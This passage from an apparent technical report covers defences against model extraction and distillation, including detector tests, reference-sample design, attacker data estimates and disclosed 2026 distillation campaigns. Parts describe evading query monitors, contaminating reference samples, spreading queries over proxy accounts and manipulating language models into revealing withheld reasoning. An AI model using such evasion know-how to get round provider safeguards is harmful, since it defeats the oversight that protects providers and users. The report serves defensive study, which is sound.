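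A more serious problem is that the honest windows don't resemble a single client's queries. Liu and colleagues split each set of honest queries into a reference pool and a smaller test pool, and drew the honest windows at random from the test pool. The pools shared no queries but came from the same source, so each window resembled the traffic that the detector had learned to treat as normal. A tax lawyer's 1,500 questions would mostly be about tax law, and might differ from the provider's overall traffic as much as an attacker's do. The 0.3% rate therefore can't be used for single accounts. It is more plausible for windows that mix many clients, but even there the random draw removes any change over time.

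Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection. She uses text chosen from Wikipedia to copy a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One version of the attack penalises choices that raise the MMD, and another picks text close to what the detector accepts.

| Attack | Detected at 5% | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 76.4% |
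| With MMD penalty | 70% | 67.4% |
| Close to accepted text | 78% | 67.1% |

At shares of 10% or more, the detector caught all three versions every time. Evasion also cut the accuracy advantage of this attacker's copy over guessing, which gives about 50%, by a third. But she had only Wikipedia text to choose from. With real film reviews, which anyone can find on the web, she could probably look more like an honest client and train a better copy.

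### When the reference is wrong

If an attacker was already active when the provider collected its reference sample, her queries become part of what the detector treats as normal. Liu and colleagues simulated this by adding attack queries to the reference:

| Attack queries in the reference | False alarms | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
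| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When attack queries make up 5% of the reference, a window with the same share of them matches it and passes. Clean windows lack those queries, so they differ from the reference and the detector flags 62.7% of them. This false alarm rate is close to the 59.7% detection rate in the first row because the MMD is the same in both directions. Even 1% contamination of the reference halves detection of windows with 5% attack queries. The two training-data templates make up 2% of WildChat-4.8M, although they would only hide an attacker who sent similar queries.

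Drift in honest traffic can set off the detector just as contamination by attack queries does. A 5% attack share moves the distribution by at most 5 points, and the detector flags this more than half the time. Copilot's honest traffic moved at least 17 points in under six months, or 5 points in about seven weeks if the pace was steady. The comparison is rough, because MMD depends on the wording and topic of queries, while Hicke and Tomlinson's categories describe what users wanted. Still, a provider that kept the same reference for half a year could expect many false alarms, and they would start sooner if the detector were more sensitive to attackers.

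Liu and colleagues acknowledge that traffic may drift, and recommend regular recalibration and tests on production traffic. A convincing test would use honest queries from later weeks than the reference traffic, in the order they arrived, and include complete histories of real clients, especially specialists and automated ones. Since the provider can't know which of its clients are attackers, the researchers would have to add attack queries themselves, including some on the same topics as the honest traffic. They would also need many clients. If none of 300 honest clients triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clients with no alarms.

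### Building a reference sample

A provider could put together its own sample in the following way.

1. Choose clients first, then take a limited number of queries from each. Suppose a service receives a million queries from 10,000 clients, and one attacker sends 100,000 of them. A random sample of queries would be 10% hers. If the provider takes at most 50 from each client, her share is only about 0.01%. This works badly if she has spread the queries over 2,000 accounts, because they would then supply about a sixth of the sample. The provider should therefore first merge accounts that share payment details or other links. For a detector that pools all traffic, it should also give heavy clients back their normal weight once it has checked who they are.

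2. Keep some clients out of the reference and the threshold setting, and use them only to measure false alarms. If the same client's queries appear on both sides, the measured rate will be too low. The held-back queries should come from later weeks, and the provider should calculate separate rates for new customers, each main language, rare professions and automated clients.

3. Screen the sample for attackers. Repeated templates, requests for training data and groups of linked accounts deserve a closer look. Removing everything unusual would be a mistake, because it would also remove honest specialists and the detector would then flag them. It is safer to find out who the client is, for instance by asking a business customer what its program does.

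4. Renew the sample every few weeks at first, and adjust the interval once the provider has measured its own drift. Each renewal gives a patient attacker another chance to get into the reference, so the provider should keep an older sample of well-known clients and compare each new one with it. If the two differ, it should find out which clients caused the change before it adopts the new sample. New customers will often be the explanation, but they need the same checks as everyone else.

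## How can a provider estimate what data an attacker could obtain?

A provider can sample honest queries from its own logs, but it has no record of the data attackers hold, so it has to estimate what they could get. Researchers who study attacks face the same problem, and their published assumptions are a poor guide for a provider.

### How researchers choose the attacker's data

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly. The reviewers had to infer most of the others from the experiments. Some papers stated a threat model that none of their experiments followed. A provider reading about an attack or a defence should check which images the researchers sent as queries, and trust that over the description of the attacker.

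In a separate review of 44 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues counted how often each grade of data appeared. Nearly half the papers gave the attacker unrelated images, about a third gave original data, and roughly three in ten gave generated images. Only eight papers (18%) used problem-domain data, and seven of those also used another grade. Yet the reviewers think attacks with problem-domain data may be the most threatening, because such images are widely available.

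Researchers probably neglect problem-domain data partly because they are harder to obtain. A researcher can get original data by splitting a standard dataset and unrelated data by downloading a different one, but problem-domain data require a second dataset with the same classes. The most common assumption in the literature is that the attacker has unrelated images. A provider that adopted it would prepare for an attacker whose queries are among the easiest to detect.

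### Can outsiders find similar data?

Two papers from 2025 make opposite assumptions about the attacker's data. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* assumes the attacker has no real images, on the grounds that providers keep their data confidential and that finding a similar dataset online is "rarely possible". Cheng and colleagues, who built the MISLEADER defence, assume that attackers may hold data as broad and as relevant as the provider's own.

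Neither paper offers much evidence for its assumption. The first cites an earlier paper on data-free extraction, and elsewhere makes only the weaker claim that a public dataset is not always available. Its experiments copy classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, for which similar public datasets exist. Cheng and colleagues cite work on large models trained on public data, which supports their claim about where providers get their data but doesn't show that an attacker could match the data behind a specialised service. Each assumption also suits the paper that makes it, because a data-free attack matters most when data are hard to find, and a defence that works without unusual queries matters most when data are easy to find.

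Both could be right about different services. But the argument from confidentiality is incomplete, because keeping a dataset secret doesn't stop outsiders from collecting similar records.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people working on AI systems in industry. About 72% said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 7% said that the data were public. Among those who kept their data closed, 47% used no public data, about 42% used some, and 17% took more than half their data from public sources. An attacker who identified those sources could collect much of the same data even if the company shared its dataset with nobody.

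The survey is less helpful for the 47%. In their case, the data an attacker could obtain depends on whether anyone else collects the same kind of data, which each provider has to find out for itself. A provider also can't infer much from its own experience with AI. People who knew more about AI, and companies that had used it for longer, tended to take less from public sources, but the correlations were weak (about −0.24 for training data).

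### What practitioners expect and have met

A provider could look at attacks that other companies have reported, but these reports may leave out stolen models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% said that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only five of their descriptions clearly matched an attack on machine learning. Three involved evasion and two involved poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. Nobody described a stolen model, but this is weak evidence that extraction is rare, because a model keeps working after it is copied and its owner may never notice.

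In one of the poisoning cases, employees of a partner company who labelled the training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They wanted to harm the model, but a labeller who wanted to copy it would also have had original data to start from.

Grosse and colleagues also asked respondents why model stealing did or didn't matter to them. The most common worry was losing intellectual property, and others mentioned competitors who could match their results with little effort. The most common reason for dismissing the attack was a feature of the respondent's application, such as the specialist knowledge needed to use the model. But competitors in the same field have that knowledge, and they are also the most likely to hold similar data.

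The answers depend partly on who is asked. Respondents who knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. A later user study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), found that concern about machine learning security was correlated with having studied privacy, but not with a background in machine learning. The team that built a model may therefore not be the best judge of who could copy it. A provider could borrow a method from *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), whose interviewers showed practitioners examples of attackers and asked how each attack would work against the practitioner's own system.

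In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, but the query budgets in the literature look less generous when the target is a commercial service. Of the 40 extraction papers they compared, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, while only 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. But 36.5% of respondents allowed no outside queries, which a provider that sells access can't do. Among those who did allow them, more than a third set either no limit or one above 100,000.

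About 10% of respondents let outsiders see a model's outputs without letting them choose the inputs. For example, a shop might use a model to rank customer reviews, and anyone can read the reviews and see their order. An attacker could collect these inputs and outputs without sending a query, so a query monitor would not detect her. Her data would also come from the honest query distribution $B$. Grosse and colleagues found little research on this kind of attack.

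### A questionnaire that asks about similar data

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a risk assessment in which the provider chooses one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions about the system. One is how easily this attacker could learn exactly which dataset the provider used, and another is how easily she could find or create a similar one, for instance from public datasets or by scraping. The five possible answers range from "very easy" to "very hard", and the software converts each to a number between 0 and 1.

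The software then scores a long list of attacks. For each attack $a$, it multiplies the scores of all the conditions the attack needs:

$$F(a) = \prod_{f} \text{Score}(f).$$

It takes the logarithm of this product and rescales it so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. Multiplying the result by the attack's success rate in published experiments on similar systems gives a likelihood $L(a)$. The final risk score, out of 10, also takes account of the harm $I(a)$ that the attack would do:

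$$S(a) = 10 \times L(a) \times I(a).$$

(This leaves out a step that combines digital attacks with physical ones. The paper also gives $I(a)$ as a product of terms $1 - \text{Score}(i)$, one for each kind of harm, which would fall as the harm grows. The description in the text fits 1 minus that product.)

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the answer about similar data matters. Suppose that the other conditions for an extraction attack multiply to 0.5, that $F$ ranges from 0.001 to 1 over the whole list, that the attack succeeds in 60% of published experiments, and that the harm is 0.8. If similar data are easy to get and the answer scores 0.8, $F$ is 0.4 and the risk is 4.2. If they are hard to get and the answer scores 0.2, $F$ is 0.1 and the risk is 3.2. Cutting the score to a quarter lowers the risk by only one point out of ten. But if any condition scores exactly zero, the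 risk is also zero, so one overconfident answer could remove an attack from consideration.

The published success rates also depend on what researchers choose to test. If few of them test problem-domain data, few of the experiments behind those rates will have used it. A language model extracted the rates from the papers. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 records by hand and found an average accuracy score of 0.8.

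The tool was tried on six working systems, including a malware classifier for email and a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. For the review model, the second-highest risk (5.6) came from an attacker who trains a substitute model on reviews from the site and uses it to write fake reviews that rank highly. The shop itself publishes the data this attacker needs. Extraction ranked fifth, at 2.7.

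People who worked on the systems generally agreed with the rankings. Three specialists, who discussed each case together, gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy, but seeing them first may have influenced their judgement. In a stricter test, the specialists would have ranked the attacks themselves before seeing the rankings, or tried to collect the similar data. They also suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system might notice a large number.

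FRAME is a useful checklist, and it makes the provider consider one type of attacker at a time. But the designer of a defence can't tell from an answer of "hard" how many samples the attacker could get, how close they would be to the training data, or what they would cost.

### Building an estimate

A provider could answer those questions with a small investigation of its own.

1. **Trace the training data.** For each source, record who collected the data, who else has a copy, and whether the public can see any of it. If much of the training set came from public sources, an outsider may be able to get original data.

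2. **Search for equivalents.** Give someone outside the team a fixed budget and a week to collect similar data from public datasets, data vendors and websites, including the provider's own. If the search succeeds, an attacker could do the same. If it fails, an attacker with more time or better contacts might still succeed.

3. **List the people who already hold samples.** These include former staff, labelling contractors, research partners, and customers with unlabelled samples of their own.

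4. **Try public models in place of data.** Generate samples using only what an outsider would know, such as the names of the classes, and count how many the target model recognises as intended. Look also for public models pre-trained on similar data, which Oliynyk and colleagues consider an overlooked part of the attacker's knowledge.

5. **Price each route.** If setting up a route costs $F$, each sample costs $c$ to collect, and a share $u$ of the samples turns out to be usable, then $n$ usable samples cost
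$$F + \frac{nc}{u}.$$

6. **Measure the similarity to $P$.** Mix equal numbers of collected samples and held-out training samples, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it is right a share $A$ of the time on new samples, the total variation distance between the two sources is at least $2A - 1$. An accuracy of 75% therefore means a distance of at least 0.5. The classifier may be relying on something trivial, such as the file format, so the provider should remove such differences first, as an attacker could.

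7. **Run the attack.** Train a substitute on each grade of data with the same number of queries and the same pre-trained starting model, and compare the copies on real test data. For each grade, also train a model on ordinary labels where they exist, to see whether the attacker needs the target at all.

If the last step shows that problem-domain data give almost as good a copy as original data, it hardly matters whether an attacker could get the original data. If the copy is much worse, steps 1 to 3 are worth more effort.

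The estimate should be the probability that an attacker who tried could get a stated amount of data within a stated time and budget. The probability that anyone will try is separate. Several people should write down their estimates independently before comparing them, because the surveys suggest that people's backgrounds affect such judgements.

### The bird classifier

Suppose the bird classifier covers 200 species, and the provider trained it on 150,000 photographs from the society's archive, which is closed to the public. When the provider traces the photographs, it learns that the photographers kept copies and posted some of them online, and that anyone can join the society for \$40 a year and browse the archive. Saving thousands of pictures might break the rules, but the rules wouldn't necessarily stop a member from doing it.

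The search for equivalents goes quickly. Holiday albums and wildlife sites have plenty of bird pictures, although rare species are harder to find. If it takes \$500 of a programmer's time to set up the collection, each picture costs \$0.01 to download and check automatically, and 40% are usable, then 20,000 usable pictures cost

$$500 + \frac{20{,}000 \times 0.01}{0.4} = \$1{,}000.$$

An image generator takes less effort, but it may draw a convincing robin and confuse two similar warblers. The provider can find the species the generator draws poorly by checking which generated pictures its own model misclassifies and asking a birdwatcher to look at a few of them.

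Suppose the trial attacks then produce a copy with 76% accuracy from archive pictures, 72% from web pictures and 58% from generated ones, while the target itself reaches 80%. The four points between archive and web pictures are too few to justify a long inquiry into the society's membership rules. Generated pictures are clearly worse, so a defence that stops only attackers who use them would miss the more serious threat. The provider could write:

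> *With \$1,000 and a month, an attacker can obtain 20,000 usable photographs covering at least 180 of our 200 species (confidence: 95%). She can also obtain 5,000 photographs from the archive (confidence: 60%). We will defend against web photographs and test every defence against archive photographs too.*
>
> *Reopen this assumption if the society changes who can see the archive, if we add species, if a large new collection of bird pictures appears, or if a new image generator draws the rare species correctly.*

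### The hospital's retina classifier

Suppose a hospital sells access to a classifier that grades eye disease. The hospital trained the model on 40,000 scans of its own patients, graded by its own specialists, and none of the scans are public. This example seems to support the view that attackers can rarely obtain similar data.

The search, however, finds an existing collection of retina scans that Atli and colleagues used for their experiments, so an outsider may not need this hospital's patients to get large numbers of scans. Many scans in such research collections already have grades. An attacker who found enough graded scans could train a model without querying the hospital, and would gain from copying only if the hospital's grades were better. The seventh step would test this by comparing a copy with a model trained on the public grades.

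The list of people who hold samples matters more here. A university partner has 8,000 of the hospital's scans, a labelling contractor once had access to some, and two researchers with access have since left. The hospital estimates a 10% chance that an attacker could get 5,000 training scans through the partner, 5% through the contractor and 5% through the former staff. These routes may not be independent, since one weak security practice could expose all three. The chance that at least one works is therefore between 10%, the largest of the three, and 20%, their sum.

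Clients may also be attackers. Suppose 60 clinics use the service, and 12 of them take more than 5,000 scans a year. These clinics already have scans, so the hospital only needs to estimate how closely they resemble its own, since the clinics' cameras and patients differ. With the clinics' permission, it could run the classifier test on a sample of their scans. An accuracy of 65% would mean a distance of at least 0.3, and the hospital could then run a trial attack to see whether that difference makes the copy any worse.

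Generated scans are the least certain route, because a specialist would have to check them. In Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey, 37.8% of respondents relied on such a domain expert for their own systems. At the \$5 per scan assumed earlier, checking 10,000 generated scans would cost \$50,000, but the hospital could judge whether the generator is any good by checking 200, for \$1,000.

The hospital's statement might be:

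> *An outsider can obtain 10,000 retina scans from other hospitals within a month (confidence: 95%). At least one client already holds 5,000 ungraded scans that would yield a copy within five points of our model's accuracy (confidence: 80%). An attacker can obtain 5,000 of our own training scans (confidence: 10% to 20%). We will treat a client with its own scans as the main extraction threat.*
>
> *Reopen this assumption if a partner or contractor reports a data breach, if we share scans with anyone new, if we start to serve clinics with different cameras, if someone publishes a large collection with better grades, or if a specialist can no longer tell generated scans from real ones. Review it in six months in any case.*

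The 80% figure most needs checking, because the hospital's choice of defence depends on it. If the trial attack with clinic scans produced a poor copy, the hospital could reasonably concentrate on defending against outsiders. If it produced a good one, a filter for unusual scans would do little against the clients with the most to gain, and the hospital would need other measures, such as contracts and limits on how many scans each clinic can submit.

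## What have attacks on deployed language models shown about these assumptions?

Few queries to a general-purpose language model are out-of-distribution, because $P$ and $B$ are both so broad. The provider trained the model on much of the public web, and clients send it contracts, recipes, broken code and school essays. Almost any prompt could therefore come from an honest client, so the provider has no test comparable to checking whether a query to a bird classifier shows a bird.

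An attacker also needs less to distil a language model than to copy an image classifier, for which she has to find suitable images. She needs only prompts, which she can take from public question sets, generate with another model, or copy from her own customers, and she then trains on the target's answers. Her data therefore matter less than her access: how many answers she can collect, through how many accounts, and which parts of the output the provider withholds.

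Distillation is also an ordinary way to build models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission.

### Random words, borrowed style and worked solutions

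Early attacks on language models targeted services that did a single task. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied services built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. One service answered questions about a passage of text. When the attacker sent it passages of random words, the resulting copy scored 79.1 on a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, compared with 90.6 for the target. With passages from Wikipedia, the copy scored 86.1. The copy was also built on BERT, so it started with most of what the target had learned about English. Krishna and colleagues thought this shared starting point made the attack possible.

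General-purpose chatbots seemed harder to copy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but the copies improved little on tests of knowledge and coding, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. This suggested that an attacker would need either a huge variety of prompts or a much better starting model.

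Open models have since become much better, and the strongest models now write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, in *s1* (2025), trained an open model on 1,000 questions with a Google model's reasoning and answers. This raised its score in a mathematics competition from 8 of 30 problems to 15. The open model had probably seen plenty of mathematics already, and the examples may mainly have taught it to work through a problem at length. Even so, an attacker who wants one ability and starts from a strong model may need very few answers.

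### The campaigns that companies have disclosed

In 2026, several companies published accounts of large-scale distillation. Each company counted exchanges on its own systems, decided which belonged to a campaign, and named the organisation it held responsible. Nobody outside the companies can check the records.

In February 2026, Google disclosed a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to make it reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending its model Claude over 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table covers both Anthropic disclosures but omits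 two companies from the second because Anthropic gave no totals for them.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 disclosure | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 disclosure | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Coding, use of tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 disclosure | Over 13 million | Not given | Coding, use of tools |
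| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day episode | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day episode | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning, coding |

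In February, OpenAI told the US Congress that DeepSeek was using new methods to get round its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in early July and tried to extract the reasoning that OpenAI withholds from clients. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their conversations with the model, without breaking into anything. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

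In November, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week and that such activity had increased considerably over the summer (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*).

### How many queries one account sends

Attackers do split their queries over many accounts, but the number of queries per account varies. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is about 56 per account, close to the 50 in the earlier example, where a detector that looks at single accounts had little evidence to use. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 270 requests over 20 days.

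Alibaba's accounts were much busier. At the peak they sent nearly 3 million queries a day, or about 860 per account. That is too many for a casual user, but a legitimate company's software could easily send as many. The per-account figure is an average, so some accounts may have sent most of the queries.

Many of the accounts didn't belong to the attacker. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through *proxy services*, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with those of unrelated customers, so one account's history could contain queries from many people, most of whom weren't trying to copy anything. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attackers can also switch accounts after a ban. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly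 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges far exceed the query budgets of the image attacks discussed earlier. At an assumed price of one cent each, they would cost \$1.5 million, and long answers could cost far more. But the attacker may not pay the full price. Anthropic says that proxy services use stolen credit cards and stolen API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model). A US government advisory on distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes companies that save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A provider that estimates an attacker's query budget from its list prices could therefore greatly underestimate it.

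An attacker may not need an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from the apps and routing services those people used. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations. In both cases, people wrote the prompts for their own purposes and the copying began after the model had answered, so a query monitor would detect nothing wrong with the prompts.

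### Prompts from the attacker's own customers

Three of the companies had a supply of realistic prompts that few academic attackers could match. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers without telling the customers. They then used such exchanges for training. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude. Anthropic noticed that most of Xiaomi's activity began as a free trial of a Xiaomi model was ending, and suspects that Xiaomi had offered the trial to collect prompts.

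Here $Q$ is about as close to $B$ as it can get. Real people wrote the prompts for their own work, so the attacker isn't imitating honest clients. These people may still differ a little from Claude's usual clients. DeepSeek, for example, forwarded requests only from people who used certain coding programs. But many of Claude's honest clients use the same programs, so the requests alone would do little to help a detector identify the attack.

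The text attackers add to their prompts can be more revealing. Alibaba attached the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. If honest clients rarely send that instruction, it is a giveaway of the kind described earlier. But an attacker who only wants ordinary answers doesn't need to add it.

A change in a client's behaviour can also be ambiguous. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic presents this as a sign of how quickly distillers adapt, but many honest clients also switch as soon as a better model comes out.

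### What withholding the reasoning achieves

A provider can return the whole chain of thought, a summary of it or only the final answer, much as an image classifier can return full probabilities or only labels. Most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September disclosure targeted the full reasoning, so attackers evidently think it is worth a lot of effort.

OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was given the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other was given what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the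 largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much ability an attacker can transfer. The results also suggest that the ordinary output is enough to train a good student, at least if the attacker can carry out the further training.

Withholding a model's reasoning works only if the attacker can't get it some other way. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes an internal test in which automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

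These are large improvements, but an average success rate can mislead when attackers can search for a method that works and reuse it. Anthropic describes a company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. If each of 12,000 attempts had a 0.2% chance of success, about 24 would succeed. This figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI's test and this campaign involved different models. A success that can't be repeated would also be of little use to an attacker. Still, a provider should ask how long it takes to find and block a working method, as well as how rarely a random attempt succeeds.

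### How the providers noticed

Repetition exposed some campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. This pattern can appear even if no single account looks odd, so a provider has to compare accounts or pool their traffic, as the traffic-window test does.

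Other evidence came from outside the text of the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent queries with coordinated timing. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and heard from other companies that had seen the same activity on their platforms. When queries come from real users, a provider may have only this kind of evidence.

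Sharing information between providers matters because one provider may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic says that Zhipu collected answers to cybersecurity problems from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. To Anthropic alone, this might have looked like a customer checking its own work. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation attempts.

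The companies' other measures are mostly stricter access controls and better detectors. Anthropic blocks requests it is confident belong to a campaign, bans the accounts behind them and asks some suspicious clients to prove who they are. In her written testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) points out that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. An identity check on every new customer would hinder proxy services, but it would also inconvenience a student who wants to try the model for ten minutes.

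The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This resembles adaptive misinformation and carries the same risk for honest clients. But the agencies report that the companies have ways of checking answers for such countermeasures.

According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting about 90% to 99% less data. That could be a success, but a company can measure only the distillation it detects. Sources in the same article said that Anthropic's restrictions pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. Anthropic describes a similar, smaller shift by Zhipu, which gave up on Anthropic's well-protected Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. A provider therefore learns little about its exposure from its safest model if it also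 sells access to an older model with many of the same abilities.

### Denials and doubts

The Chinese embassy dismissed a White House memo with similar accusations as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the September allegations. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

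The accusers also have their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse and have urged the US government to act against them, as Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for limits on advanced chip exports. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but OpenAI and Anthropic could help outsiders judge them by letting an independent investigator examine the records.

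The government advisory doesn't independently confirm the details either. It says that DeepSeek used American models, including GPT-5, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that period and months after R1's release, so the advisory's dates and its list of models can't both be right as they stand. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions.

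Evidence that a company collected answers doesn't show how much it gained from them. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence called the gains "meaningful" but said Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. A fair estimate would need a comparison with a student model trained on the same prompts but with answers from another source, which many image experiments lacked.

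In a report carried by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that the use of American models' output had spread from research into industry. This evidence doesn't depend on a provider's detectors. It supports the claim that the practice is common in China, but it doesn't confirm the number of accounts or exchanges in any particular campaign.

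### The attackers nobody catches

The disclosed campaigns are the ones that providers caught and chose to publish. If the figures are accurate, the best-equipped attackers can, at a minimum, use thousands of accounts, send millions of queries, recover from bans and obtain prompts from real users. Others may have more accounts or hide better. The figures don't show what a typical attacker can do.

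Small campaigns are probably missing from the record. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes one small campaign from the Reuters review. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers published their work, but if they hadn't, a large service could easily have missed 5,000 answers among its traffic.

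Suppose a provider catches 90% of campaigns with more than a million queries but only 5% of those with about 5,000. If it catches nine large campaigns and one small one, the best estimate is that there were about 10 large campaigns and 20 small ones. Nine-tenths of the campaigns it could disclose would be large, even though two-thirds of all campaigns were small. Nobody has published the detection rates needed to make this correction for actual campaigns.

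The names on the list also depend on which attackers are easier to detect and which cases are disclosed. Anthropic doesn't allow use from China, so a Chinese company's traffic breaks its rules whatever the prompts contain, and the proxy accounts give investigators leads. An American start-up that distilled Claude from an ordinary paid account would leave fewer traces. The September disclosure covers what Anthropic calls its most notable and novel cases, so it isn't a random sample even of the campaigns Anthropic found.

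For the same reasons, the rise from 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure to about 190 million in September doesn't show that distillation became twelve times as common. The attackers may have grown more active, but Anthropic also had better detectors by then, and the periods differ. When proxy accounts are shared, investigators may also attribute one company's queries to another or include queries from unrelated customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how widespread distillation is in China's AI industry. They are even less informative about the share $\pi$ of another provider's clients who are attackers, so a provider that needs $\pi$ to predict its false alarms can't take it from them.

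## Do the same assumptions mislead defences against membership inference and evasion?

An attacker who wants to copy a model can often make up for poor data by sending more queries. This is harder in membership inference, where the attacker wants to know whether a particular record, say a patient's retina scan, was in the training data. The model's answer to that scan means little by itself, because any decent model gives a confident answer to a clear scan of a healthy eye. The attacker also has to know how a model trained without the scan would have answered, and for that she needs data like the provider's.

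### Comparing the target with reference models

The simplest attack doesn't account for this problem and predicts that a record was a member if the model's error on it is small. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right about 60% of the time. But among its most confident predictions, the 1% of images with the smallest errors, only 48% were members.

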